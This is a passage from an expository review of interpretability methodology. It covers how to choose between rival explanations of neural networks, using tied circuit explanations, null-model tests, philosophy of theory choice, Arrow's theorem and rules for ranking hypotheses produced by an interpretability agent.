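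Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. The most important matrices shuffle five evenly spaced vectors in the same way that the rearrangements shuffle the five objects. Each neuron is associated with a pair of these vectors and lowers the score of answers that would line up two different vectors, which the right answer never does. The weights that feed an input into a neuron have this structure exactly when they have both properties the earlier teams reported. Both teams had therefore described individual neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine.

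Wu and colleagues' compact proofs settled the dispute for about half of the 100 networks. They supported a third explanation that neither earlier team had proposed, and gave no useful guarantee for either of the older ones. The interventions were much less decisive, because the results pointed in the same direction as before when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments of Stander and colleagues on a network that the position account could not describe.

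The literature now treats the question as settled. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, cite the 2024 paper as reconciling the two descriptions. They restricted the network's representation of its inputs to a 16-dimensional space calculated in advance from the task, and the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. This result doesn't distinguish matrices from positions, because the space contains both the entries of the four-by-four matrices and the numbers in the table above.

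### Tied for now or tied for good

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a choice between theories when it does not settle which one to accept. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself, because predictions also depend on other assumptions. Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit because the list of known planets was incomplete. Leverrier proposed another unseen planet when Mercury also strayed, but that time the error was in Newton's law. The useless guarantee for the position account is similarly ambiguous, because the account may be wrong or its translation into a proof may be too pessimistic.

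The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument in 1951 to all of a person's beliefs, any of which they can keep by changing enough of the others. Another worry is that two complete theories might agree on every possible observation. For example, Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant speed.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in 1991 that rival theories rarely stay tied. A theory's predictions depend on the instruments and background knowledge of the time, and both improve. They added that evidence can favour one of two theories with identical predictions if it supports a broader theory that implies only one of them. For example, a well-supported law about how training shapes attention heads could favour one explanation of a particular head, even if no experiment on that head could separate it from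 its rivals.

Their reply applies to networks in an unusual way, because researchers can already read and change every activation and so don't need to wait for better instruments. Two explanations usually tie because nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish them, or because the standard for accepting an explanation is too loose. In a small enough network, researchers can test every candidate explanation and count how many meet the standard.

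### 45,543 explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could implement.

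They searched from circuits to algorithms and from algorithms to circuits. In the first search, they tested every possible part of the network by itself, then looked for every way to read the neurons of a successful circuit as logic gates. In the second, they took two ways of computing XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps, keeping only matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

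| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits with perfect accuracy | 85 |
| Consistent readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Combinations of a circuit and a reading | 45,543 |
| Perfect alignments for the two algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect alignments, each with more than one set of neurons, so the score could not determine which algorithm the network uses. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit with just one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates.

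Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. A complete search of it was not feasible, so they examined only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked.

These counts exaggerate how many different explanations of the network there are. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by one connection, and the same algorithm counts once for each group of neurons it fits. A circuit also only has to give the right answers, which is a weak requirement with two binary inputs. The tie between two algorithms on IIA is more serious, because researchers use that score to tell algorithms apart.

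Preferring the smallest circuit would leave fewer explanations to choose from, but in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not narrow them to one. They also doubt that an extra neuron is a good enough reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

### Queries, permitted explanations and error

A tie depends on what one asks of an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this precise by describing every interpretability task with three choices:

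- the queries, which are the questions about the network that an explanation should answer, and how much each one counts
- the permitted explanations, such as circuits or linear probes
- the error measure, which compares an explanation's answer with what the network does.

An explanation $e$ is then as good as its average error over the queries:

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(q(\text{network}),\,S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

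Here $q(\text{network})$ is the true answer to query $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer explanation $e$ gives, and $D$ is the error measure. The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest error, not counting others that differ from it only in ways the researcher has agreed to ignore. If even the lowest error is high, the right explanation is probably not among those permitted.

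Many familiar scores fit this scheme. For instance, IIA is one minus the average error when the queries are interchange interventions and each wrong output counts as an error of 1.

The paper's example has an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if $A$ or $B$ is 1. The permitted explanations are the four possible circuits, and any component outside the circuit is set to 0. The table gives each circuit's error when $X$ is 1 half the time, both on ordinary inputs and when a researcher forces one component to be 1.

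| Circuit | Ordinary inputs | $A$ forced to 1 | $B$ forced to 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| $A$ only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 17% |
| $B$ only | 0% | 50% | 0% | 17% |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three circuits score perfectly on ordinary inputs. Two of them are equally small, and there is no good reason to prefer either. Swapping $A$ and $B$ would leave the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the two components alike must rank these two circuits equally. Preferring simpler circuits also does harm here, because it eliminates the only circuit that includes both paths.

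The interventions break the tie. Forcing $B$ to be 1 makes the network output 1 even when $X$ is 0, which the circuit with only $A$ cannot predict. Both experiments are necessary, because if we forced only $B$, the circuit with only $B$ would still predict every output correctly.

In such a case, adding queries can eliminate explanations from a tie for the perfect score but can't add any to it, provided that some permitted explanation answers all the queries perfectly, including the new ones. This is a small, exact version of Laudan and Leplin's argument. But the example's author knows that both paths exist and so knows where to intervene. In a large network, a backup path might operate only on certain inputs, and the hard part is finding an experiment that reveals it.

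*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes ties like this one, which arise because the network has several sufficient paths, from ties that arise because the set of permitted explanations is too flexible. More interventions are the main remedy for the first kind. For the second, it is better to restrict the set, as researchers do when they rule out the unrestricted alignment maps that can match a network to any algorithm for its task. Simplicity and the other virtues that Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend are legitimate ways to do this, but they don't guarantee a unique answer.

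### Tests on random networks

The paper takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested thousands of measurements without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance.

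Researchers can create a dead salmon for almost any interpretability method by running it on a computational null, a network known to lack the mechanism. Suppose the method achieves a score $T$ on the real network and scores $T_1,\ldots,T_B$ on $B$ random ones. The probability of doing this well by chance is estimated as

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of }T_b\ge T}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the real one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, $p$ can fall below 0.05 only if the real network outperforms all of them.

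The paper applies this test to probes trained on BERT, an early language model. The probes distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance on every layer. But no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A review's words already contain some information about its tone, and that information remains after passing through random layers. For parts of speech, only the probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

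The choice of null determines what a successful result shows. The paper tests whether Pythia-160M computes where places are by keeping the trained token vectors and randomising only the layers after them. The vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates, and the random layers' outputs still explained about 38%. The trained network did clearly better in its final layers, so the trained layers add some geographical information.

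A test like this can show that a method finds structure where there is none, but it gives no reason to prefer one of two explanations that both pass. A circuit with only $A$ and a circuit with only $B$ would both easily outscore circuits from a random network, and they would still be tied with each other.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

Tied circuits may be less of a problem if they are interchangeable versions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then other tokens, then "A B C", and should continue with "D". In five Pythia models, the researchers kept the task the same but searched for circuits separately with rare, fairly common and very common words.

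In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average only 37% of the connections that either contained. But circuits from two searches within the same band shared just 39%, so most of the difference came from the search rather than the words.

The differences also hardly affected what the circuits could do. The researchers took the connections shared by every band and added those the search had found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough on their own to achieve nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy. Results were broadly similar on a second task, subject-verb agreement.

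A control makes this more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablations had confirmed that the transformers used different components for each rule. The method found circuits with little overlap, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. This shows that the method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

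Mahale's results for the IOI task seem to contradict this, because those circuits showed little agreement in which sentences they got right. But Mahale varied the whole procedure, whereas *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mostly varied the words and kept the procedure fixed. Repeating one procedure may well produce interchangeable circuits even if changing the procedure does not. There is a hint of this in the copying study, where circuits of the same size found by a faster search method in the four larger models were right on only 2% to 15% of examples, compared with 88% to 96% for the original circuits.

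The two studies may also disagree less about individual examples than they appear to. In the copying study, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. But two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree in this way on 82% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. So neither study provides good evidence that different circuits make the same mistakes. Unrelated mistakes don't prove there are two mechanisms, since two incomplete copies of one mechanism could easily fail on different examples.

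Some of the causal evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker than its score makes it seem. Swapping activations between rare-word and common-word examples transferred the answer at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But the swaps worked best late in the network, where the answer may already be settled, and a swap there could succeed no matter how the network reached the answer. The transfer of connections between bands is better evidence. It supports the claim that circuits from one well-tested procedure can be versions of one mechanism, but it doesn't support extending that claim to any two circuits with good scores.

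### What to do about a tie

The most useful response to a tie is usually another experiment for which the surviving explanations predict different results. In the example with $A$ and $B$, two interventions are enough. The group networks needed much more work, including a new explanation and a way to turn it into a proof. When further tests are impractical, or when every candidate makes the same predictions, researchers have to choose how to report the remaining explanations.

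*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the surviving explanations instead of picking one. With only ordinary inputs, for example, the data show that a path through $A$ or a path through $B$ is sufficient, but not whether the network has both. Reporting every survivor avoids presenting an arbitrary choice as a discovery. But a list of 45,543 explanations is unusable, so a long list needs a summary of what the explanations have in common and which differences would matter to a user.

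A more abstract description can sometimes provide this. One can treat $A$ and $B$ together as a single variable, "a copy of the input", and then there is no need to choose between them. In the copying task, the connections that most searches find play a similar role. This is close to Dellsén's advice to believe only what the leading candidates agree on. But the abstract description leaves out detail that an engineer may need. Someone who wants to stop the network from passing on its input has to know that there are two paths to cut. A description can also become too abstract to explain anything. The 45,543 explanations of the XOR network all agree that it computes XOR, which was already known. The dispute about rearrangements, by contrast, moved forward because Wu and colleagues looked at the neurons in more detail.

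Accepting several explanations is reasonable when they serve different purposes. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Physicists use whichever makes a problem easier. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict which rearrangement a network will name can think in terms of matrices or positions. But if one explanation entails that the hidden layer multiplies matrices and the other entails that it doesn't, they can't both be true, however useful they are. A researcher who wants to know the mechanism should then say that the question is open.

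## Combining the criteria into a ranking

Rival explanations usually have different strengths. One may fit the data slightly better, another may be shorter, and a third may best predict the effects of intervening on the network. To rank them, a researcher or agent needs a rule for weighing these strengths.

### Shared values, different weights

*Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (Kuhn, 1977) lists five features of a good scientific theory: accuracy, consistency (with itself and with other accepted theories), scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Kuhn accepts the traditional view that these are the right criteria, but argues that they don't settle which theory to choose, because they are imprecise and often conflict.

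Astronomers ran into both difficulties when they compared Ptolemy's theory, which puts the Earth at the centre, with Copernicus's, which puts the Sun there. Copernicus's theory was no more accurate until Kepler drastically revised it, more than 60 years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's theory was more consistent with the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Which theory was simpler depended on what one counted. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work with either theory, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of the planets' motion, while Ptolemy needed two.

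Two scientists could therefore agree on all five criteria, weight them differently, and choose different theories without either being irrational. On Kuhn's view there are many acceptable rules for combining the criteria and no neutral way to pick one.

The choice between circuits can also depend on which criterion someone values most. Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of head and position to the published IOI circuit, and the larger circuit reproduced far more of GPT-2 small's errors. Someone would choose it over the original if they cared more about accuracy on rare cases than about simplicity.

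### Criteria as voters

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that combining criteria has the same structure as combining votes. Each criterion puts the theories in order, much as each voter puts the candidates in order, and a rule has to turn these rankings into one. An obvious rule is to prefer whichever of two theories does better on more criteria. With three theories, this can go wrong:

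| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | X | Y | Z |
| Accuracy | Y | Z | X |
| Scope | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on simplicity and scope, Y beats Z on simplicity and accuracy, and Z beats X on accuracy and scope. The rule puts X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, so no theory is best.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes well beyond majority rule. Earlier writers had compared particular voting procedures, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, Arrow started with a list of requirements and asked which procedures meet them. Okasha adapts four of them to theories:

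- The rule produces an overall ranking whatever the rankings by the individual criteria are.
- A theory that is better than another by every criterion ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two theories depends only on how each criterion orders those two, and not on any third theory.
- No criterion is a dictator, meaning that a theory which does better on it always ranks higher, however badly it does on the others.

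Each requirement seems modest, but no rule can meet all four if there are three or more theories. This is worse than the situation Kuhn described, because there are no acceptable rules rather than too many.

The theorem would not apply if scientists considered only two theories at a time, but they often have more to choose from. Asking only for the best theory instead of a full ranking does not help much either, because similar impossibility results hold once the choice must meet a few reasonable requirements.

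### Ways around the theorem

The economist Amartya Sen argued in reply to Arrow that rankings contain too little information, and Okasha applies this argument to science. A ranking can show that one theory is simpler than another but not by how much. Replacing the ranks with numbers helps, as long as one can also compare a gain on one criterion with a loss on another.

Bayes' rule can weigh an explanation's prior against its likelihood because both are probabilities. Akaike's penalty for extra parameters also weighs simplicity against fit, by setting how much each added parameter must improve the fit to justify including it.

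Stegenga, in a reply also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that this way out is available for most of science. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts that it often isn't, but adds that the criteria needn't share a scale. If each has a true zero and no negative values, one can compare percentages, for example a 15% gain in accuracy with a 10% loss of scope. That is enough to avoid Arrow's result, but it doesn't determine whether the trade is a good one. With richer information, many different rules meet the requirements, which leads back to Kuhn's view that no single rule is uniquely correct.

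Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that the theorem doesn't apply because its first requirement is too strong. New data can change which theory fits best but not which is simplest, so most combinations of rankings never occur. In a toy model with seven theories and two criteria, a rule would have to handle 2,236,627,849 combinations to meet the requirement, although at most 511 are possible. But Morreau also shows that related theorems require much less variety in the combinations, and that even the toy model has enough to limit the choice of rule.

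A rule that handles every combination is useful in practice because, as Boyer-Kassem (2026) notes in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, people want to use one rule in many situations. An interpretability pipeline applies the same rule to thousands of features. The lengths of two particular labels never change, but the shorter label will fit better for some features and worse for others.

Boyer-Kassem's own solution is to use grades, such as "Good" or "Fair", on a scale that all the criteria share. An earlier paper, *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, also avoids Arrow's result with qualitative judgements. Under the rule that Boyer-Kassem recommends, Majority Judgment, a theory's overall grade is the median of its grades, and the neighbouring grades break ties. Suppose an astronomer grades the two theories like this:

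| | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very good |

Both theories have a median grade of "Good", and Ptolemy's ranks first because its other grades are closer together. If simplicity counts twice, Copernicus's ranks first. Using grades avoids Arrow's problem, but someone still has to choose the weights.

### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

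Ayonrinde and Jaburi made the most thorough attempt so far to say which criteria should count in interpretability. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework of 2025 was partly a response to the dispute about whether networks combine rearrangements using matrices or positions. It begins with four conditions that an explanation must meet to be valid at all:

- It is model-level, so it concerns the network itself and not, say, the method of sampling text from it.
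- It is ontic, so it refers only to things that really exist in the network.
- It is causal-mechanistic, so it gives a continuous chain of causes and not just a correlation.
- It is falsifiable, so it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

A feature label such as "the phrase 'so far'" doesn't describe a chain of causes by itself, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi give partial credit to a method whose results can form part of a causal explanation.

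Valid explanations can then be better or worse, according to virtues from four accounts of explanation:

| Account | Virtues |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | Accuracy, precision, prior probability, descriptiveness, co-explanation, power, unification |
| Kuhn's | Accuracy, consistency, scope (treated as unification), simplicity, fruitfulness |
| Deutsch's | Falsifiability, being hard to vary |
| Nomological | Appeal to general laws |

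Precision here means making narrow, risky predictions. "Objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "objects fall". Descriptiveness is how well an explanation fits each observation separately, and power is the part of precision that concerns each observation separately. The nomological account goes back to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who held in 1948 that explaining something means deducing it from premises that include a general law.

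Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. They show why accuracy is not among these with the example of a complete record of every calculation a network performs on an input. The record is perfectly accurate, and it is also precise, consistent, causal and falsifiable. By their own assessment it has 7 of the 14 properties on their list, but it explains almost nothing because it compresses nothing and predicts nothing new.

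They also assess four kinds of method:

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering inputs or activations | Falsifiable; using fewer clusters makes it simpler | No causal mechanism; unusual inputs can cause trouble |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Falsifiable; tested on new data; one dictionary covers a whole layer | Some features hardly affect the output, so they are easy to vary |
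| Circuits | Causal, falsifiable, tested by intervention | Little unification or co-explanation; no general laws |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity together | Nobody knows how to scale them to large models |

Compact proofs get the highest ratings, although they only test an explanation that somebody has already supplied. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and Jaburi co-wrote one of the main papers on compact proofs.

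The framework is a good checklist, but it doesn't rank hypotheses. Its rubric is for judging whether a method rewards precision or simplicity, so it gives the same result for all five hypotheses about head 9.9, since one agent produced them all. Most of the virtues also have formulas, but many of these require the probability that an explanation assigns to the data, which an English sentence doesn't specify.

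The framework doesn't weight the virtues either. Where accuracy conflicts with simplicity, Ayonrinde and Jaburi advise aiming for the best trade-off and leave researchers to decide what that is for their purposes. Giving every virtue the same weight would not be neutral, because accuracy already includes descriptiveness and co-explanation, and precision includes power and unification. The framework also doesn't specify how large a lead one explanation needs to count as better, or what to report when two explanations each have virtues the other lacks.

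### Seven metrics and an average

InterpAgent, the system that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built to label features, does have a rule. It works like this:

1. Start with one or more hypotheses about a feature.
2. For each hypothesis, write 12 sentences that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and run them through the network.
3. Score each hypothesis on seven metrics.
4. Rank the hypotheses on each metric, and average each hypothesis's ranks.
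5. Look at the metrics on which the hypotheses did worst, write a revised hypothesis, and repeat for a few rounds.

Five of the metrics use a language model to interpret the hypothesis: detection, fuzzing, embedding similarity, an overall rating, and a rating of how much better the hypothesis fits the activating sentences than the other sentences. The remaining two, a p-value and an effect size, compare the feature's activations on the two sets of sentences. The effect size is the difference between the two average activations divided by the typical spread of activations.

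The system is also meant to drop dominated hypotheses, which are those that another hypothesis at least matches on every metric and beats on at least one. Dropping them can't eliminate the winner, because a dominated hypothesis always has a worse average rank than the one that dominates it. But Marin-Llobet and Ferrando left dominated hypotheses in their published rankings.

InterpAgent can also steer the network. When it amplified a feature it had interpreted as Spanish, a model that had recommended Italy for a holiday recommended "España" instead. Steering is the only causal test of the feature's effect, and by default it doesn't count towards the ranking.

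To find out whether revision helps, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared a one-shot label with the revised labels from up to four rounds:

| Model | One-shot label ranked first | A revised label ranked first | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The metrics that judged the revised labels had also guided the revision, so the labels may have improved only by those metrics. The one-shot label was also compared with up to four revised labels. If all five were equally good and their scores unrelated, a revised label would come first 80% of the time by chance, or closer to 50% if the revised labels were nearly identical to one another. With Claude, the one-shot label came first for 16.7% of features, and the labels from the four rounds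 for 16.7%, 21.7%, 21.7% and 23.3%, all close to the 20% expected by chance. Revision may still have helped, but showing that would require comparing the first and last labels directly on new sentences.

The metrics also have problems. The fuzzing test marks one or two random tokens in an activating sentence and gives credit if the judge accepts them as the cause of the activation. This penalizes precise labels, which should usually lead the judge to reject random tokens. The p-value and the effect size measure nearly the same property, so that property gets two of the seven votes.

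The hypotheses also seem to be tested on different sentences. The effect size depends only on the test sentences and the feature's activations, but for one feature that responds to informal French, it ranged from −0.72 to 2.53 across hypotheses. An agent could therefore improve a label's rank by writing easier test sentences for it.

### How a third hypothesis can change the winner

Averaging ranks has a further flaw that better metrics wouldn't remove. Suppose four of the seven metrics favour hypothesis A over hypothesis B, and three favour B over A. Adding up the ranks gives A 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10 points and B 11, and since lower is better, A wins. The agent then proposes a third hypothesis, C, with these results:

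| Number of metrics | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | C | A |

The totals are now:

- A: 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 13
- B: 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 12
- C: 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 17

B wins, although neither A nor B has changed and four of the seven metrics still favour A over B. C comes last overall but changes the winner because it falls between B and A on three metrics, which puts A two places behind B on those metrics instead of one. Removing dominated hypotheses wouldn't help, because C beats A on three metrics and B on one, so neither dominates it.

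This violates Arrow's requirement that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on a third. Boyer-Kassem describes how strange this would look in ordinary science, with someone preferring one of two theories, then deciding the other is best after a colleague suggests considering a third. An interpretability agent is especially vulnerable to such reversals because it adds a hypothesis in every round, often a slight rewording of an earlier one.

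Something similar happened with the feature for which InterpAgent reported two competing labels, "coding snippets and equations" and one about medical research. Among six hypotheses, the coding label led with 16 rank points to the medical label's 18. But on the published scores, each label beats the other on two metrics and they tie on three, so they would have 10.5 points each if only these two were ranked. The coding label's lead came entirely from including the other four hypotheses, though none of them ranked above either label overall. This did no harm because the system reported both labels.

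### Four rules and three hypotheses

Other rules have different weaknesses, which are easiest to see on the same data. Suppose three incompatible hypotheses about an attention head, D, E and F, are all valid and about equally detailed, and an agent has tested them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known sentences predicted correctly, of 40 | 39 | 38 | 36 |
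| Interventions predicted correctly, of 20 | 12 | 17 | 18 |
| New sentences predicted correctly, of 40 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
| Length in words | 6 | 20 | 9 |
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

**Averaging ranks** over the first four rows puts D first with 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7 points, ahead of E with 8 and F with 9. This rule assumes that one place is worth the same on every metric, however large the difference in scores. D's lead of one known sentence over E counts as much as E's lead of five interventions over D. But if a true hypothesis predicts each intervention correctly 90% of the time, it would get 12 or fewer of 20 right, as D did, only about once in 2,400 tries. Averaging ranks therefore puts D first even though it is almost certainly wrong about the mechanism.

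**Bayesian scoring** picks E. Suppose again that a true hypothesis gets each prediction right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that a false one's mistakes count against it at the same rate. Each additional correct prediction then multiplies a hypothesis's odds by 9. Over all 100 tests, D was right 88 times, E 93 times and F 89 times, so the posteriors are in the ratio

$$D:E:F \;=\; 0.5 : 0.2\times 9^5 : 0.3\times 9 \;\approx\; 0.5 : 11{,}810 : 2.7$$

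E gets more than 99.9% of the probability. The priors hardly matter, and adding a fourth hypothesis would hardly matter either, because it couldn't change the odds between any two of the first three.

This confidence depends on the tests being independent, and sentences from a few templates are not independent. F made five more mistakes on sentences than E. If all five came from one template, they might be the same mistake, and should then count about as much as one. That would cancel F's lead of one intervention, so the ranking would depend on the priors, and F would be ahead by 3 to 2.

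**A Pareto set** keeps every hypothesis that no other dominates. D is best on known sentences and length, E on new sentences, and F on interventions, so all three stay. The rule requires agreement about which direction is better on each criterion, but no weights or comparisons between criteria. It is safe but often eliminates little. If two equally good hypotheses have unrelated scores on seven metrics and never tie, the probability that either dominates the other is only 1 in 64. Adding even a worthless metric makes elimination rarer. In the example, D's failure on interventions counts as just one weakness among others.

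**Ordered gates** apply the criteria one at a time. A hypothesis must be valid, then pass the intervention tests, then predict new data. The simplest remaining hypothesis is chosen. Suppose the pass marks are 16 of 20 interventions and 34 of 40 new sentences. D fails on interventions, E and F pass both tests, and F is chosen because it is shorter.

Gates resemble a rule that Okasha considers and rejects, in which one criterion decides and the others only break ties. Okasha objects that nobody knows what order the remaining criteria should come in, and that always preferring the better fit leads to overfitting because real data contain noise. Using new data instead of known data helps reduce overfitting, and pass marks prevent tiny differences from deciding the ranking. Without pass marks, F would beat E by 18 interventions to 17, regardless of the other criteria.

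The drawback of a gate is that all scores above the pass mark count the same. E's three extra correct predictions on new sentences don't improve its rank, although under the Bayesian assumptions they favour it over F by a factor of 729. If the pass mark for new sentences were 36 instead of 34, F would fail and E would win. An agent should therefore set the pass marks before it sees any scores, and report any hypothesis that narrowly failed or came close to the winner. If two hypotheses that pass are equally simple, it should report both.

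A gate can also eliminate a true hypothesis if the test is unsuitable, such as a simple ablation used to test whether head 16.1 of Llama-3-8B is a backup. Before an agent discards a hypothesis for failing an intervention, it should check that the hypothesis predicted a result other than the one observed.

Ordering the gates, like choosing weights, requires a judgement about what matters. Interventions come early because they are the best evidence about mechanisms. Someone who only wants to predict the head's behaviour on similar sentences could leave out the intervention gate. D would then pass, with 37 of 40 new sentences predicted correctly, and would rank first because it is the shortest.
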